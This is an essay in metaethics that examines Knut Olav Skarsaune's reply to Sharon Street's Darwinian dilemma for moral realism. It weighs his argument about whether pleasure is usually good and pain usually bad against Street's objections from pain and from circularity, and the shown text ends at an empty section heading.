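# Skarsaune's "Survival of the Iffiest": a realist reply to Sharon Street's Darwinian dilemma

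## Street's challenge and what an answer must show

Realism about value is the view that some truths about what is good, what is bad and what people have reason to do hold independently of our attitudes. On this view, cruelty could be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Evolutionary debunking arguments try to undermine realism by appealing to the origins of our values. If natural selection gave us certain values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, it is unclear why those values should also be correct. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) presents one of the most influential arguments of this kind. Williamson recounts in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) that when he asked the editors of an Oxford handbook for the best objections to moral realism, they nominated Street's article and two chapters of a book by Jonas Olson. Williamson published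 a reply to Street in 2025, which Clarke-Doane discusses in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026).

In *Darwin and Moral Realism* (2011), Knut Olav Skarsaune replied that realism survives Street's argument whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. To judge his reply, readers need to know what Street asks of realists and why she thinks they have no answer.

### What Street means by realism

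Street uses "evaluative attitudes" to cover desires, approval and disapproval, unreflective tendencies to experience one thing as calling for another, and judgments about value. She defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value are independent of all these attitudes.

A view is not realist merely because it makes the truth about a person's reasons independent of any single judgment. Constructivists, for example, think a person's reasons depend on which of her value judgments would survive if she made them all coherent, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They can agree that people sometimes have reasons they fail to notice, but they are still antirealists because they think the truth about those reasons depends on the person's attitudes as a whole.

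Street uses Hitler to illustrate the kind of independence the realist has in mind. Hitler's moral depravity depends in one way on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved had he valued peace and human rights. But given what he did value, the realist thinks he was depraved whatever he or anyone else might think about it, now or on reflection. A moral truth can therefore be partly about someone's attitudes without those attitudes making the moral standard correct. Pain is a borderline case, and Street and Skarsaune draw the line differently, because Skarsaune takes realism to require independence only from beliefs or judgments.

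Street's target includes non-naturalists, who think that truths about value are irreducible and cause nothing. It also includes naturalists who identify values with natural facts and hold that our attitudes do not determine which facts those are. Peter Railton's theory of a person's good falls outside it, because he identifies her good with what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. A change in her attitudes could therefore change what is good for her.

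### The evolutionary premise

Street's argument starts from the empirical claim that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on what human beings value. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would have left few descendants. Street supports the claim by comparing judgments we make with their opposites. We widely accept that we have reason to do what promotes our survival, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to treat people well if they have treated us well. It is logically possible to judge the opposite in each case, for example that being treated well is a reason to do harm in return. The absence of such judgments is what one would expect if selection had shaped our values. Street adds that chimpanzees also seem to feel a pull towards helping those who have fed or groomed them.

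Street thinks that selection influenced these judgments only indirectly. Whether someone believes that we ought to help those who help us probably depends more on culture or upbringing than on genes. But our ancestors could inherit basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective, wordless motivational pulls like the one a bird may feel towards feeding its young. The capacity for full judgment came later and built on these tendencies. Because people can notice a tendency in themselves and disown it, Street needs only the claim that if the basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments would also have differed, in loosely corresponding ways. If human males had evolved like lions, with a strong urge to kill offspring that were not their own, our considered views about infanticide would presumably be different.

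Street admits that this is speculative, and she makes her argument conditional: if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes, certain philosophical results follow. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about her hypothesis and that of another debunker, Richard Joyce. It would be risky for a realist to rest the whole defence on such doubts. Street observes at the end of her article that the same problem would arise for any other cause that shaped our values extensively enough, provided that the best scientific account of that cause makes no use of independent truths about value. Skarsaune largely grants Street's evolutionary premise, so his reply has to work even if that premise is true.

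### The dilemma

Street then asks what relation holds between the selective pressures that shaped our values and the independent truths in which the realist believes. The realist can deny that there is one or assert that there is. (Readers who go to the papers themselves should watch the numbering. Street's first horn denies a relation, while Skarsaune's first horn asserts one, and in the penultimate draft of his paper he once writes "first horn" where his argument needs the second. It is safer to speak of the no-relation horn and the relation horn.)

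On the no-relation horn, selection shaped our values without regard to the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course, which would get you there only by luck. There are a huge number of logically possible value judgments, and selection favoured the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce. It would be an astonishing coincidence if those were also true, so most of our value judgments are probably false.

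Street treats this sceptical result as too far-fetched to accept but does not argue against it. Selim Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, points out that scepticism about value is a legitimate position, and that Street's argument, if it works, leaves a choice between antirealism and scepticism. This conclusion is weaker than hers, though still very unwelcome to most realists.

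One could respond that people have long argued about ethics, and that this reflection may have corrected evolution's influence on their values. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she denies that it gives us a way to check them that is free of that influence. When we reflect on a value judgment, we test it against our other value judgments, together with the non-evaluative facts. If most of the judgments we began with were wrong, we have been relying on wrong judgments to test the others. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also rejects the appeal to reflection, arguing that moral reflection is not autonomous.

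Street does not think the same worry applies to science. A creature that misjudged where the fire was could get burnt, so we have good reason to think selection favoured accuracy about our surroundings. Her case against reflection, however, requires that nearly all of our original value judgments were false. If a realist could show that selection left us with a sizeable number of true ones, reflection could start from those.

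Street thinks the relation horn is the more plausible choice for the realist. The philosopher Hopster describes her puzzle as one of explaining a coincidence that many metaethicists assume, namely that the judgments we were caused to make largely coincide with the true ones. The natural realist explanation is the tracking account, which holds that selection favoured those of our ancestors who could grasp truths about value, because grasping them aided survival and reproduction. Derek Parfit suggested to Street in correspondence that the ability to respond to reasons might be to us what speed is to the cheetah.

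That is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a rival in Street's adaptive link account. According to this account, value judgments spread because they connected our ancestors' circumstances with useful responses. Judging that one should return a favour gets a person to return it, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface or a Venus flytrap shuts on an insect. The behaviour brings the benefit whether or not the judgment is true.

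Street prefers the adaptive link account on three grounds:

- **Parsimony.** It explains the same judgments without supposing that there are any independent truths about value.
- **Clarity.** Defenders of tracking owe an account of why grasping these truths would have helped anyone. It is obvious why it helps to notice a predator. But plenty of truths are useless to an organism, and most would only waste energy on an ability to detect electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies. An irreducible truth about value cannot burn or eat anybody, so its usefulness needs explaining.
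- **Explanatory reach.** It accounts for the particular judgments we find, including some we later reject. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. That plausibly helped our ancestors' kin and allies, whereas few realists would want to say that we acquired the tendency because outsiders really do deserve less. It also explains why nobody thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. All that the tracking account adds on this point is that the judgment is false.

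The adaptive link account is only a sketch. Berker notes that it assumes value judgments motivate us, and that some of them, such as the judgment that an act is permitted but not required, have no obvious motivational effect. He also asks why we did not simply evolve the motivations, which would have taken fewer resources. Street concedes in a note that she has not explained this, and guesses that the answer lies in the flexibility of judgment. These objections do little to support the tracking account, which Skarsaune thinks Street is probably right to reject. A disposition to believe that one has a duty to care for one's children may well be an advantage, but having the belief only if and because it is true adds nothing to that advantage.

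Street also answers two objections. A naturalist might say that goodness is an ordinary natural fact, which we evolved to detect as we evolved to detect cliffs. Street replies that identifying that fact means relying on the very value judgments that selection influenced, so the same question arises about them. A realist might instead say that moral insight is a by-product of some other capacity, as our ability to do astrophysics surely is. Street replies that an ability this specialised, like the developed human eye, is very unlikely to have arisen by accident from something unrelated. If the underlying capacity was connected with truths about value, the realist still has to explain the connection.

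### How antirealism avoids the problem

Street takes the relation horn herself, but reverses the dependence by making the truth about value a function of our attitudes. Selection, along with many other causes, gave us our starting stock of these attitudes. On the constructivist version, the truth depends on which judgments survive scrutiny in light of the rest. Breaking one's bones is bad, and it is no accident that we think so, because selection led us to that judgment and it survives scrutiny. The view still allows for error, since a man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgment would not survive scrutiny by his other values. The antirealist can also accept whatever causal story scientists arrive at.

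Berker doubts that this explains as much as Street needs. On her kind of constructivism, a person's reasons depend on that person's own attitudes. That may explain why Ann is usually right about her own reasons, but not why she should be right about Ben's. If Berker is correct, Street has to worry, as realists do, about how many of our beliefs her explanation covers.

### The gap in the argument

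To complete the dilemma, Street also needs to show that a realist who asserts a relation must accept the tracking account. She reasons that if the truths are independent of our attitudes, then selection either tracked them or distorted our view of them, and "there is no other way to go."

Berker distinguishes two senses of "tracking". In the broad sense, selection tracked the truth if it tended, by any route, to bring our value judgments into line with the independent truths. In the narrow sense, it tracked the truth only if it did this *because* making true judgments helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street's three grounds count against the narrow claim, but a realist who asserts the relation is committed only to the broad one. In later work Street describes the relation as selection pushing our judgments towards the truth, which leaves open how it might have done so.

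Beliefs often line up with truths that neither cause them nor result from them. In Berker's example, a friend intends to stay home sick tomorrow and tells you so. You believe that he will stay home, and he does. His intention caused both your belief and his staying home. Your belief did not keep him there, and his staying home could not have caused a belief you formed the day before.

A third-factor account applies this structure to value. Some further fact helps cause our belief, by making it useful for our ancestors to hold, and also helps make the belief true. The one change is that this fact grounds the truth about value instead of causing it, in the way that breaking a promise makes an act wrong. Truths about value then need no causal powers, and a realist can also accept the adaptive link account. Berker credits Robert Nozick with the first such reply, in 1981. Nozick thought that helping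 one's children serves reproductive fitness through the same features that make it ethical. David Enoch later built an account on the assumption that survival is good, and Skarsaune builds his on pleasure and pain.

To answer Street, a realist must do more than show that such an account is possible. The causal half has to be scientifically acceptable, so it cannot rely, even implicitly, on ancestors who detected moral truths. The account also has to cover enough of our beliefs. If it vindicated little beyond our beliefs about toothache, the realist would be back on the no-relation horn for most of what people value, a worry that Skarsaune raises about his own proposal. Finally, the account must not assume what is in dispute. This condition is the hardest to apply, because every third-factor account contains some claim about value, such as that survival is good, and selection presumably influenced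 our belief in that claim. Street thinks that relying on such a claim begs the question. A realist who disagrees has to explain why this evaluative belief can be trusted while the origins of the others are under suspicion.

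## Skarsaune's argument, case by case

Skarsaune's reply centers on a claim about value that he labels P: pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad. He neither asserts nor denies P, but argues that realists can answer Street whether it is true or false.

### What P claims

P concerns what is good or bad for the person who has the experience. Skarsaune also puts it in terms of reasons. If an event would give someone pleasure, that is a reason for her to bring it about, and if it would cause her pain, that is a reason for her to prevent it. These reasons are agent-relative, meaning they are reasons only for her, whereas an agent-neutral reason is a reason for everyone. So if Ann has a headache, P implies that she has a reason to take an aspirin, but not that Ben has any reason to fetch her one.

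Skarsaune uses "usually" to mean that the vast majority of pleasures are good and the vast majority of pains bad. He does not specify the exceptions (a sadist's pleasure is an obvious candidate), because his argument requires only that they be rare. P is also true if there are no exceptions. P is much weaker than hedonism, since it allows many things besides pleasure and pain to be good or bad.

### The form of the argument

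P is either true or false, so Skarsaune can argue by cases:

- If P is true, there is a relation between selection and the truth about value, and realists can explain it without the tracking account. The relation horn is then tenable.
- If P is false, there is no such relation, and many or most of our value beliefs are probably false. But anyone should expect that result if P is false, so the no-relation horn is then tenable.

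Either way, Skarsaune concludes, Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had.

The title plays on "survival of the fittest", and the "iffy" claims are the two conditionals. Skarsaune thinks realists do better to defend these than to claim categorically either that we have a good deal of moral knowledge or that we have none. He adds in a note that he would answer scepticism in general the same way. Street would still ask what entitles a realist to believe P, but neither conditional includes the claim that P is true.

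### If P is true

Skarsaune's explanation starts from the fact that we feel pleasure and tend to pursue things because they give us pleasure, a capacity we presumably owe to evolution. Evolution did not simply motivate animals to do whatever they believed would help them reproduce. Skarsaune guesses that this is because our traits grew out of traits that had worked in much older species, and because dispositions to enjoy certain things stored information about fitness efficiently in the genes. An animal that enjoys fruit, for example, will tend to eat it without needing to know anything about reproduction.

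Once animals had this capacity, selection could influence what they enjoyed. Some of our ancestors took pleasure in nourishing food, sex, social status and the welfare of their children, and they would have pursued these things more vigorously than others did. If this made them more likely to get these things, and if getting them aided reproduction, they would have left more offspring. Their dispositions would then have spread, insofar as they were heritable. Likewise, animals that found injury painful would have tried harder to avoid it.

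So far this explains what we enjoy and pursue, but not what we believe. To explain belief, Skarsaune relies on Street's own view that primitive attitudes heavily influence our considered judgments. People who enjoy something and feel drawn to it tend to judge that it is good.

The things selection led us to value in this way are things we enjoy. If P is true, most of them are good for us because we enjoy them. So to the extent that selection shaped our value beliefs through pleasure and pain, it pushed them towards the truth.

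On Skarsaune's account, evolution produced the good things and our favourable attitudes to them together, by making the things pleasant. This doesn't require ancestors who could detect truths about value, whereas the tracking account holds that those truths came first and our ancestors benefited from grasping them. Skarsaune calls his view a pre-established harmony account, a phrase from Leibniz, who thought that God had arranged mind and body from the start so that they would agree without acting on each other.

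On Skarsaune's realist account, evolution made certain activities pleasant but did not make their pleasantness good. If P is true, then it is an independent fact about value that pleasant things are usually good, and this would have held whatever our ancestors had come to enjoy. Luck therefore matters much less than in Street's analogy of the drifting boat, because selection could have led us to enjoy different things and most of them would still have been good for us.

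The account has one more link than the simplest third-factor accounts, in which a single fact makes a belief both useful and true. Here, eating fruit aided reproduction, so it became pleasant, and its pleasantness makes it good. Berker allows for such structures, where one fact explains why the belief was useful, another makes it true, and the two are causally connected.

Skarsaune credits David Enoch with using Leibniz's phrase in this debate. Enoch's *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) offered an explanation of the same kind, based on the premise that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed us towards beliefs that favour survival, and if survival is good, some of those beliefs are true. Nozick's 1981 version appealed instead to the helpfulness of ethical behaviour.

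Skarsaune starts from a different premise than Enoch and, unlike Enoch, argues by cases. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, groups him with Enoch and others who assume some substantive moral claim and use it to show that our moral beliefs are mostly reliable. Klenk's description covers only half of Skarsaune's argument, since Skarsaune also asks what follows if his claim is false.

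### Sweet food and lions

The account works best for sweet food. Horn points out in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* that when food was scarce, it was adaptive to want the foods with the most calories. Suppose some of our ancestors enjoyed ripe fruit more than others did, ate more of it and left more descendants. We inherited their taste and judge that there is something good about eating sweet things. If P is true, that judgment is usually correct, because eating sweet things is pleasant. If our ancestors had done better on leaves, we would presumably enjoy leaves, and we would be right to think there was something good about eating them.

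The example also shows how Skarsaune's premise differs from Enoch's. As Horn notes, a taste for sugar and fat now leads many people to obesity and heart disease. Where eating cake no longer helps anyone survive, the goodness of survival gives us no reason to eat it. But the pleasure remains, so P still implies that a person who likes cake has some reason to eat it. Other reasons may well outweigh this one, including the pain that heart disease would cause her later.

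Street's example of humans who had evolved like lions is a harder test. She describes the males' urge to kill offspring that are not their own as a motivational tendency and does not mention pleasure. But suppose that selection had produced this urge by making the males enjoy the killing, and that they could reflect and make moral judgments. They would presumably judge that killing a rival's young was the right thing to do.

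If P applies to this case, the male's enjoyment is good for him, and the prospect of it gives him some reason to kill. One could reply that pleasure in killing is among the exceptions. That is reasonable for us, but among creatures who got much of their pleasure from killing, the exceptions might not be rare, and P might then be false of them. Even if the enjoyment is good for the male, P does not imply that the killing is right or that it is wrong. The cub's pain is bad for the cub, but P is agent-relative, so it does not follow that the male has any reason to stop.

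This is a problem for the account. The same mechanism that led our ancestors to enjoy seeing their children thrive, and to judge that they should look after them, would have led these creatures to enjoy killing other males' young and to judge that they should do it. If enjoyment were enough to make our judgment true, it would make theirs true as well. A realist who thinks that we are right and they would be wrong needs some further truth about value, and an explanation of why selection led us, but not them, to believe it.

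Street also imagines that we had evolved more like bonobos and felt that sex with all kinds of partners was called for in all kinds of situations. This case is easier for P, because if those involved enjoyed the sex, they would be right to think it was good for them. P seems to work well for judgments about what is good for the person judging, but much less well for judgments about how to treat others.

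### How much of what we value does P support?

Skarsaune knows that his account covers only one route by which selection influenced our beliefs, and other routes may have distorted them. He gives two reasons to think this does not push the realist back onto the no-relation horn.

One is that the other routes seem weaker. We cannot help thinking that it is bad to starve, to break our arms and legs, or to have everyone we know shun us. But Skarsaune thinks we can resist the three innate tendencies he finds in Street's article that seem unrelated to pleasure and pain: to return good for good and ill for ill, to admire altruism, and to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Christian ethics rejects reciprocity (he cites Luke 6:27–35, where Jesus tells his listeners to love their enemies), Nietzsche and some of his followers reject the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune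 knows reject treating outsiders worse.

Some religious traditions seem to reject the goodness of pleasure too, which would undermine the contrast. Skarsaune replies that they object to pleasure's effects, which doesn't imply that pleasure is bad in itself. As he understands Buddhist doctrine, pleasure is bad because it helps bind us to a form of existence in which pain never ceases. Certain ascetic Christians thought pleasure harmed the soul.

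This reply is plausible, but one could read the other examples just as charitably. The passage in Luke tells people not to return harm for harm, and to lend without expecting repayment. It does not deny that someone who has received a kindness has a reason to return it, and it promises a great reward to those who love their enemies.

A more basic difficulty is that when some people reject a tendency, this shows only that people can resist it, which Street accepts. The tendency may still strongly influence what most people believe. Horn makes a related point about changes in American attitudes towards women and racial minorities over the last 150 years. Those changes may have no evolutionary explanation, but they are compatible with a strong evolutionary influence on moral judgment, just as differences between identical twins are compatible with a strong genetic influence on personality. He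 also suggests that selection worked mainly on very general dispositions about matters such as harm, fairness, loyalty and purity. If so, few moral judgments will be free of its influence, and a few dissenters are not enough to show that this influence is weak.

Skarsaune's list of exceptions is also short because he thinks pleasure explains the love of children. Street's examples include the judgments that family members' interests give us reasons and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Skarsaune can say that our ancestors enjoyed their children's welfare and came to value it, and that they were right to value it if P is true. But P may not support what parents actually believe.

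If P is true, a mother who is pleased that her daughter is doing well benefits from that pleasure, and she has a reason to help her daughter because doing so will please her. P also implies that the daughter's pleasures are usually good for the daughter, so the mother is right to think that a happy childhood is good for her child. But most parents also believe that a child's welfare is good in itself and gives them a reason to protect it whether or not they will enjoy the result. A dying mother who puts money aside for her daughter's education does not think her reason depends on how pleased she will feel. Judged by P alone, false news that the daughter was flourishing would do the mother just as much good as the truth, if it pleased her as much and she never found out.

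If the mother believes only that her daughter's welfare is good, Skarsaune can say that her belief is true, though not for the reason she would give. If she believes that her daughter's welfare is good in itself, or that she has a duty to promote it, P does not make her belief true. One could add the premise that everyone has reason to promote everyone's pleasure, but that is an agent-neutral claim, which Skarsaune distinguishes from P, and it would not explain why parents owe more to their own children.

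Horn raises a similar worry about Enoch. The claim that survival is somewhat good is compatible with the view that natural beauty matters far more and that we should all give up our lives for it. It is also compatible with the view that excruciating suffering is a good that outweighs survival. P is an improvement, since it rules out the view that such suffering is usually good for those who undergo it. But P leaves open how much pleasure and pain matter compared with anything else, such as beauty or fairness, and many of our value judgments are about what matters more.

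Skarsaune is also optimistic because he thinks realists can tolerate more error than Street believes. Realism about any subject implies a greater risk of error than the usual kinds of antirealism do, and some people become realists precisely because they think antirealism makes error too unlikely. In his view, selection pushed us towards the truth about nourishment, health, happiness, social standing and sex, where its influence was strongest. It may have led us into error in more peripheral areas, where he thinks its influence was weaker.

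Whether a realist can accept this depends on which beliefs count as peripheral. Our duties to others, including our own children, are central to morality, even if they are peripheral among our value beliefs as a whole. The realist could hope to justify beliefs about these duties by reflection. David Copp, whom Horn quotes, argues that realists need only enough true beliefs for reflection to correct the rest. A person who knows that her own pain is bad for her might conclude that other people's pain matters too. But that conclusion does not follow from P, so the realist would have to explain how the person could know the extra premise.

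Skarsaune considers the basic account incontrovertible, given P, but calls his case for its coverage "admittedly less conclusive". He thinks the verdict depends partly on how strong and wide-ranging the evolutionary influence was, and partly on how much scepticism a realist should accept before giving up realism. He also mentions that political and economic pressures have influenced our value beliefs, but doesn't pursue the point.

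### If P is false

Now suppose that P is false. Then pleasure is not usually good for the person who enjoys it, or pain is not usually bad for the person who suffers it, or both. Skarsaune asks which of our other beliefs we would have to give up.

If pleasure is not usually good, then most beliefs of the following kind are false: that, other things being equal, liking a dish is a reason to choose it over one we dislike, that opera lovers have more reason than other people to buy a ticket, and that a happy day at the beach is better than a dull one at work. If pain is not usually bad, then we are generally mistaken to think that the pain it would cause is a reason not to hit ourselves with a hammer, or that stopping a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. We are also mistaken to think that root-canal surgery is better with anaesthesia.

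These beliefs concern a person's own pleasure and pain. Skarsaune adds a premise to extend the argument to beliefs about other people's: if the fact that something would please a person is not even a reason for her to bring it about, it is hard to see how it could be a reason for anyone else. The premise is plausible, and it greatly widens the range of beliefs that would be mistaken. We would usually be wrong to think that it is better to cheer people up than to depress them, that army cooks have reason to make the food tasty, or that we should give an aspirin to someone with a headache.

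Skarsaune also lists the belief that we have a reason not to torture people. This example works less well than most of the others, because torture may be wrong for reasons besides the pain, such as the violation of the victim's rights. In most of the other examples, only pleasure or pain seems to matter.

He concludes that if P is false, many of our value beliefs are false. Whether most are depends on how many of them involve pleasure and pain, and on how seldom pleasure is good or pain bad. Street holds this result against the no-relation horn, but in this case, Skarsaune replies, it is simply correct, and "it is not an objection to a map that it fits the terrain." An antirealist who supposed that P was false would have to say the same about aspirin and anaesthesia. (The abstract of Skarsaune's published article confirms that he means the no-relation horn here, despite the slip in his draft.)

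Skarsaune overstates one step when he claims that if P is false, there is no relation between selection and the truth about value. If pleasure were good in only two-thirds of cases, P would be false, since two-thirds is not a vast majority, but selection might still have pushed us some way towards the truth. Enoch's premise about survival could also be true if P were false. This does Skarsaune's argument little harm, because any remaining relation would only help the realist, and Skarsaune needs only the claim that if P is false, many or most of our value beliefs are false.

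That conditional, however, does not widen the account's coverage when P is true. A house may fall down if you remove one wall, but that doesn't mean the wall could hold up the roof alone. A realist could accept P, agree with everything Skarsaune writes about aspirin and army cooks, and still have no explanation of why selection would have led us to the truth about duty, fairness and what people deserve.

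## Street's objections: pain and circularity

The doubts so far concern how many of our value beliefs P would support. Street has two objections to a realist's relying on P at all. She thinks that pleasure and pain depend on our attitudes, so their value cannot be independent in the way realism requires. She also thinks that a realist who defends our value beliefs by appeal to one of them begs the question. She published both objections before Skarsaune's paper appeared, the first in her 2006 article and the second in a 2008 reply to David Copp, another realist. Skarsaune answers only the objection about pain, and he writes that he aims to deny the final word to Street, "or at least to Street (2006)".

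### The Pain Dilemma

Realists often appeal to pain, and Street expected them to do so here. They might argue that evolution explains why we feel pain when we are cut or burnt, and that pain is bad by its nature, whatever our attitudes. Street addresses the version she finds hardest to refute, which is that a person's pain gives that person a reason to stop it. This is also the version in P.

Street's reply, the Pain Dilemma, is based on a proposed condition for pain, that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it to count in favour of whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. The realist can reject or accept this condition.

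If the realist rejects it, then a sensation could be a pain even if we enjoyed it as we enjoy a massage. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg. Medication stops the sensation in his leg from bothering him, and then a miracle drug makes him enjoy it. If the sensation is still a pain, the realist has to say that he still has a reason to get rid of it. Street finds this implausible. The patient should let his leg heal because he needs to walk, but losing a sensation he enjoys counts slightly against healing. A realist who insists that the sensation is bad also faces the Darwinian dilemma again. Creatures that enjoyed the feeling of their bones breaking would have left few descendants, and this explains why we hate that feeling without assuming that the feeling is bad.

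If the realist accepts the condition, then nothing is a pain unless the creature that has it evaluates it negatively, so the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude. Street compares this to the phrase "Juliet's beloved", which refers to Romeo only because Juliet loves him. She thinks a parallel argument works for pleasure.

Skarsaune replies that Street fails to distinguish four states: disliking a sensation, feeling motivated to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. The two beliefs cannot be necessary for pain, because animals without concepts can feel pain. Dislike probably is necessary, and motivation may be, but realists never claimed that value was independent of those. Thomas Nagel thinks our aversion to physical pain is involuntary, yet he treats its badness as a model case of objective value. Derek Parfit thinks that our disliking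 a sensation is part of what makes it painful. Skarsaune mentions that Parfit wrote this after Street's article appeared, so Nagel's view is better evidence of what her opponents thought at the time.

Skarsaune is a little unfair to Street. He complains that she waits until thirty-five pages after defining realism to reveal that "evaluative attitudes" include the responses involved in pain. But her opening definition already lists desires and unreflective tendencies. She also says that the attitude involved in pain may be no more than a motivational push, which many animals can feel, so she need not say that pain requires beliefs. His better point is that he knows of no realist who holds the view she refutes.

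### What should value be independent of?

Skarsaune takes realism to require only that value be independent of beliefs or judgments. So for him, realism about pain means that a person who is in pain and judges that it isn't bad is mistaken, unless her case is one of the exceptions.

His definition allows for P, but it also allows for views that most realists would reject. Suppose someone thinks that cruelty is wrong only because people feel horror at it, and that it would be fine if we came to enjoy it. Horror is not a belief, so this view would count as realist. Clarke-Doane similarly complains that Williamson's kind of realism does not give self-identified realists everything they have wanted.

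Realists have another option, which Berker discusses in connection with preference utilitarianism, the theory that we ought to do whatever best serves everyone's preferences. If that theory is true, what we ought to do always depends on attitudes, because preferences are attitudes. But its defenders can still hold that preferences matter whether or not anyone thinks or wants them to. A realist about pain can likewise accept that nothing is painful unless the sufferer dislikes it, while claiming that the principle "suffering is bad for the sufferer" holds whatever attitude anyone takes to it. She can then agree with Street about the patient with the miracle drug, who is not suffering because he enjoys the sensation.

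The realist needs the principle to be independent of our attitudes, and the Pain Dilemma does not challenge that. Berker thinks Street in effect distinguishes realism from antirealism in the same way, but he points out that Bernard Williams and David Lewis, whom she counts as antirealists, would then no longer qualify. Both make reasons or values depend on attitudes, but neither claims that attitudes also explain why this dependence holds.

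I think most realists would agree that the Pain Dilemma therefore fails as a reason to give up P. But once the realist claims independence for the principle instead, Street can ask how anyone knows that the principle is true.

### The charge of circularity

Selection presumably also influenced our belief in P, so Street can raise the Darwinian dilemma again for that belief, "one level up", as Berker puts it. The realist cannot answer by reusing Skarsaune's explanation, because that explanation assumes P.

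In her 2008 reply to Copp, Street makes the related charge that such defences are "trivially question-begging". She objects that Copp assumes a large set of views about how we have reason to live, notes that evolution pushed us towards those views, and offers this as an explanation of why we got them right. She thinks this only restates the coincidence. As Berker documents, she repeated the charge in a 2011 paper and in "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It", which circulated as a manuscript before it was published in 2016. The charge applies to third-factor accounts generally, including Skarsaune's if a realist uses it to show that our value beliefs are reliable.

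One might worry that this standard would rule out any defence of perception too, since we learned about evolution by using our senses. Street responds by contrasting two defences, which Berker labels Account A and Account B:

- **Account A.** There are six chairs, a laptop and a table around me. Evolution gave me the capacity I used to judge this. So I have reason to think the capacity is reliable.
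- **Account B.** People can run into medium-sized objects, eat them or be eaten by them. Creatures that detected such objects accurately therefore tended to leave more offspring. I descend from such creatures, so I have reason to think my capacity to detect these objects is reliable.

Street admits that Account B is also ultimately circular, because it relies on what we have learned through perception. But she thinks it gives us good reason to trust our senses, whereas Account A gives us none. Her view is understandable, because however bad my eyesight was, I could follow Account A by listing what I seemed to see and declaring that I had seen it correctly. Account B, by contrast, explains why accurate perception would have helped.

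Street thinks third-factor accounts resemble Account A, while Berker thinks they are closer to Account B because they combine several specific claims to explain our reliability. Skarsaune's account resembles each in one respect. Like B, it describes a mechanism that could have turned out to have little to do with what we value. But the mechanism explains only why we enjoy and value certain things. The claim that those things are good comes directly from the beliefs under suspicion, as in Account A.

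Suppose that evolution had produced creatures who cared above all about counting blades of grass. They could copy Skarsaune's argument and say that if counting grass is good, then evolution pushed them towards the truth. Their conditional would be as sound as the original, but it would not persuade us that counting grass is good.

Street makes this point with a lottery analogy. There are countless coherent systems of values, including that of an ideally consistent Caligula who lives for torture. The realist thinks that one or a few of these systems are correct, and that ours is among them or close to one. Street argues that if the realist can support this only with her own values, she is like someone who insists, on the sole ground that she bought a ticket, that she has won the New York Lottery.

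### Clocks and odds

Parfit thinks Street is asking for something impossible. In *On What Matters*, he imagines a despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We would fail, but our failure would not be evidence that the clock was wrong. Likewise, nobody could show that selection led us to true value beliefs without assuming something about which value beliefs are true.

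Parfit is right that failing this test is not evidence of error. But Street also describes how the clock was set. If we learned that someone had set it without looking at the time, we would stop relying on it until we could check it. Richard Chappell, in *Moral Lottery* (2011), endorses Parfit's reply but acknowledges that Street's argument includes more than the despot's demand.

Chappell's own reply is that we need not treat all systems of values as equally likely to be correct. We give every lottery ticket the same small chance of winning because we know how the draw works, but no draw settled which values are correct. He considers it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is intrinsically bad than that it is intrinsically good, and he finds nothing in Street's argument to change his mind.

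Chappell admits that realists must consider themselves lucky, since other causes could have given us other values. He thinks they are lucky to have acquired a sound way of thinking, like someone who narrowly escaped a cult upbringing, and that this luck does not show their thinking to be unsound. That seems right if we already have reason to believe that we are the ones who escaped. But the cult's members would say the same about themselves, and Chappell accepts that no neutral test can decide between the two.

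### Does Street's own view pass the test?

Berker applies Street's demand to her own view. Her constructivism holds that a person's reasons depend on that person's own value judgments, which is also a claim about what makes something a reason. One can therefore ask how Street knows that this claim, out of all the possible ones, is true.

Street replies that she does not rely on her values to support her view, since an alien with entirely different values could consider the same arguments and reach the same conclusion. Berker doubts this, partly because Street's case against realism draws on intuitions about when pain gives us reasons, as in her example of the patient. Her view also seems to imply that an ideally consistent Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people for fun. An alien who was more certain that this is false than of any other claim about reasons would have no cause to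 become a constructivist.

Berker finds a further assumption in Street's example of Beth, who wants to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long life. Beth does not know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street thinks that Beth's reasons depend on whichever of her two judgments is more deeply hers. Street measures depth by how strongly Beth holds a judgment and how central it is to her other judgments. But people could disagree about how to weigh strength against centrality without misunderstanding the concepts, so Street needs a substantive view about reasons here too.

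If Berker is right, Street cannot claim that antirealism escapes a problem that defeats realism, but this does not show that realists have solved it. Berker thinks it may have no satisfactory solution, because it is an instance of the much older problem that we cannot show our basic faculties are reliable without using them. He doubts that even Account B helps. If we found a history book of unknown origin and read halfway through it that inspectors had destroyed all the inaccurate books of this kind, we would not trust it any more for that. The comparison is slightly unfair to perception, because predictions based on what we see can fail, whereas a book's author can leave such failures out. Value beliefs do not seem to face such tests.

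Berker also argues that the dilemma is weaker against beliefs about what *makes* something good than against beliefs about which things are good. It is harder to see how beliefs of the first kind would have helped our ancestors, and less alarming if we lack that kind of knowledge. Aristotle knew a good deal about water without knowing about hydrogen and oxygen. This is a fair point about abstruse principles, but a weaker defence of P, because Street has a simple explanation of why we would believe that pain is bad, and it would be alarming not to know whether it is.

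### Can debunkers use moral premises?

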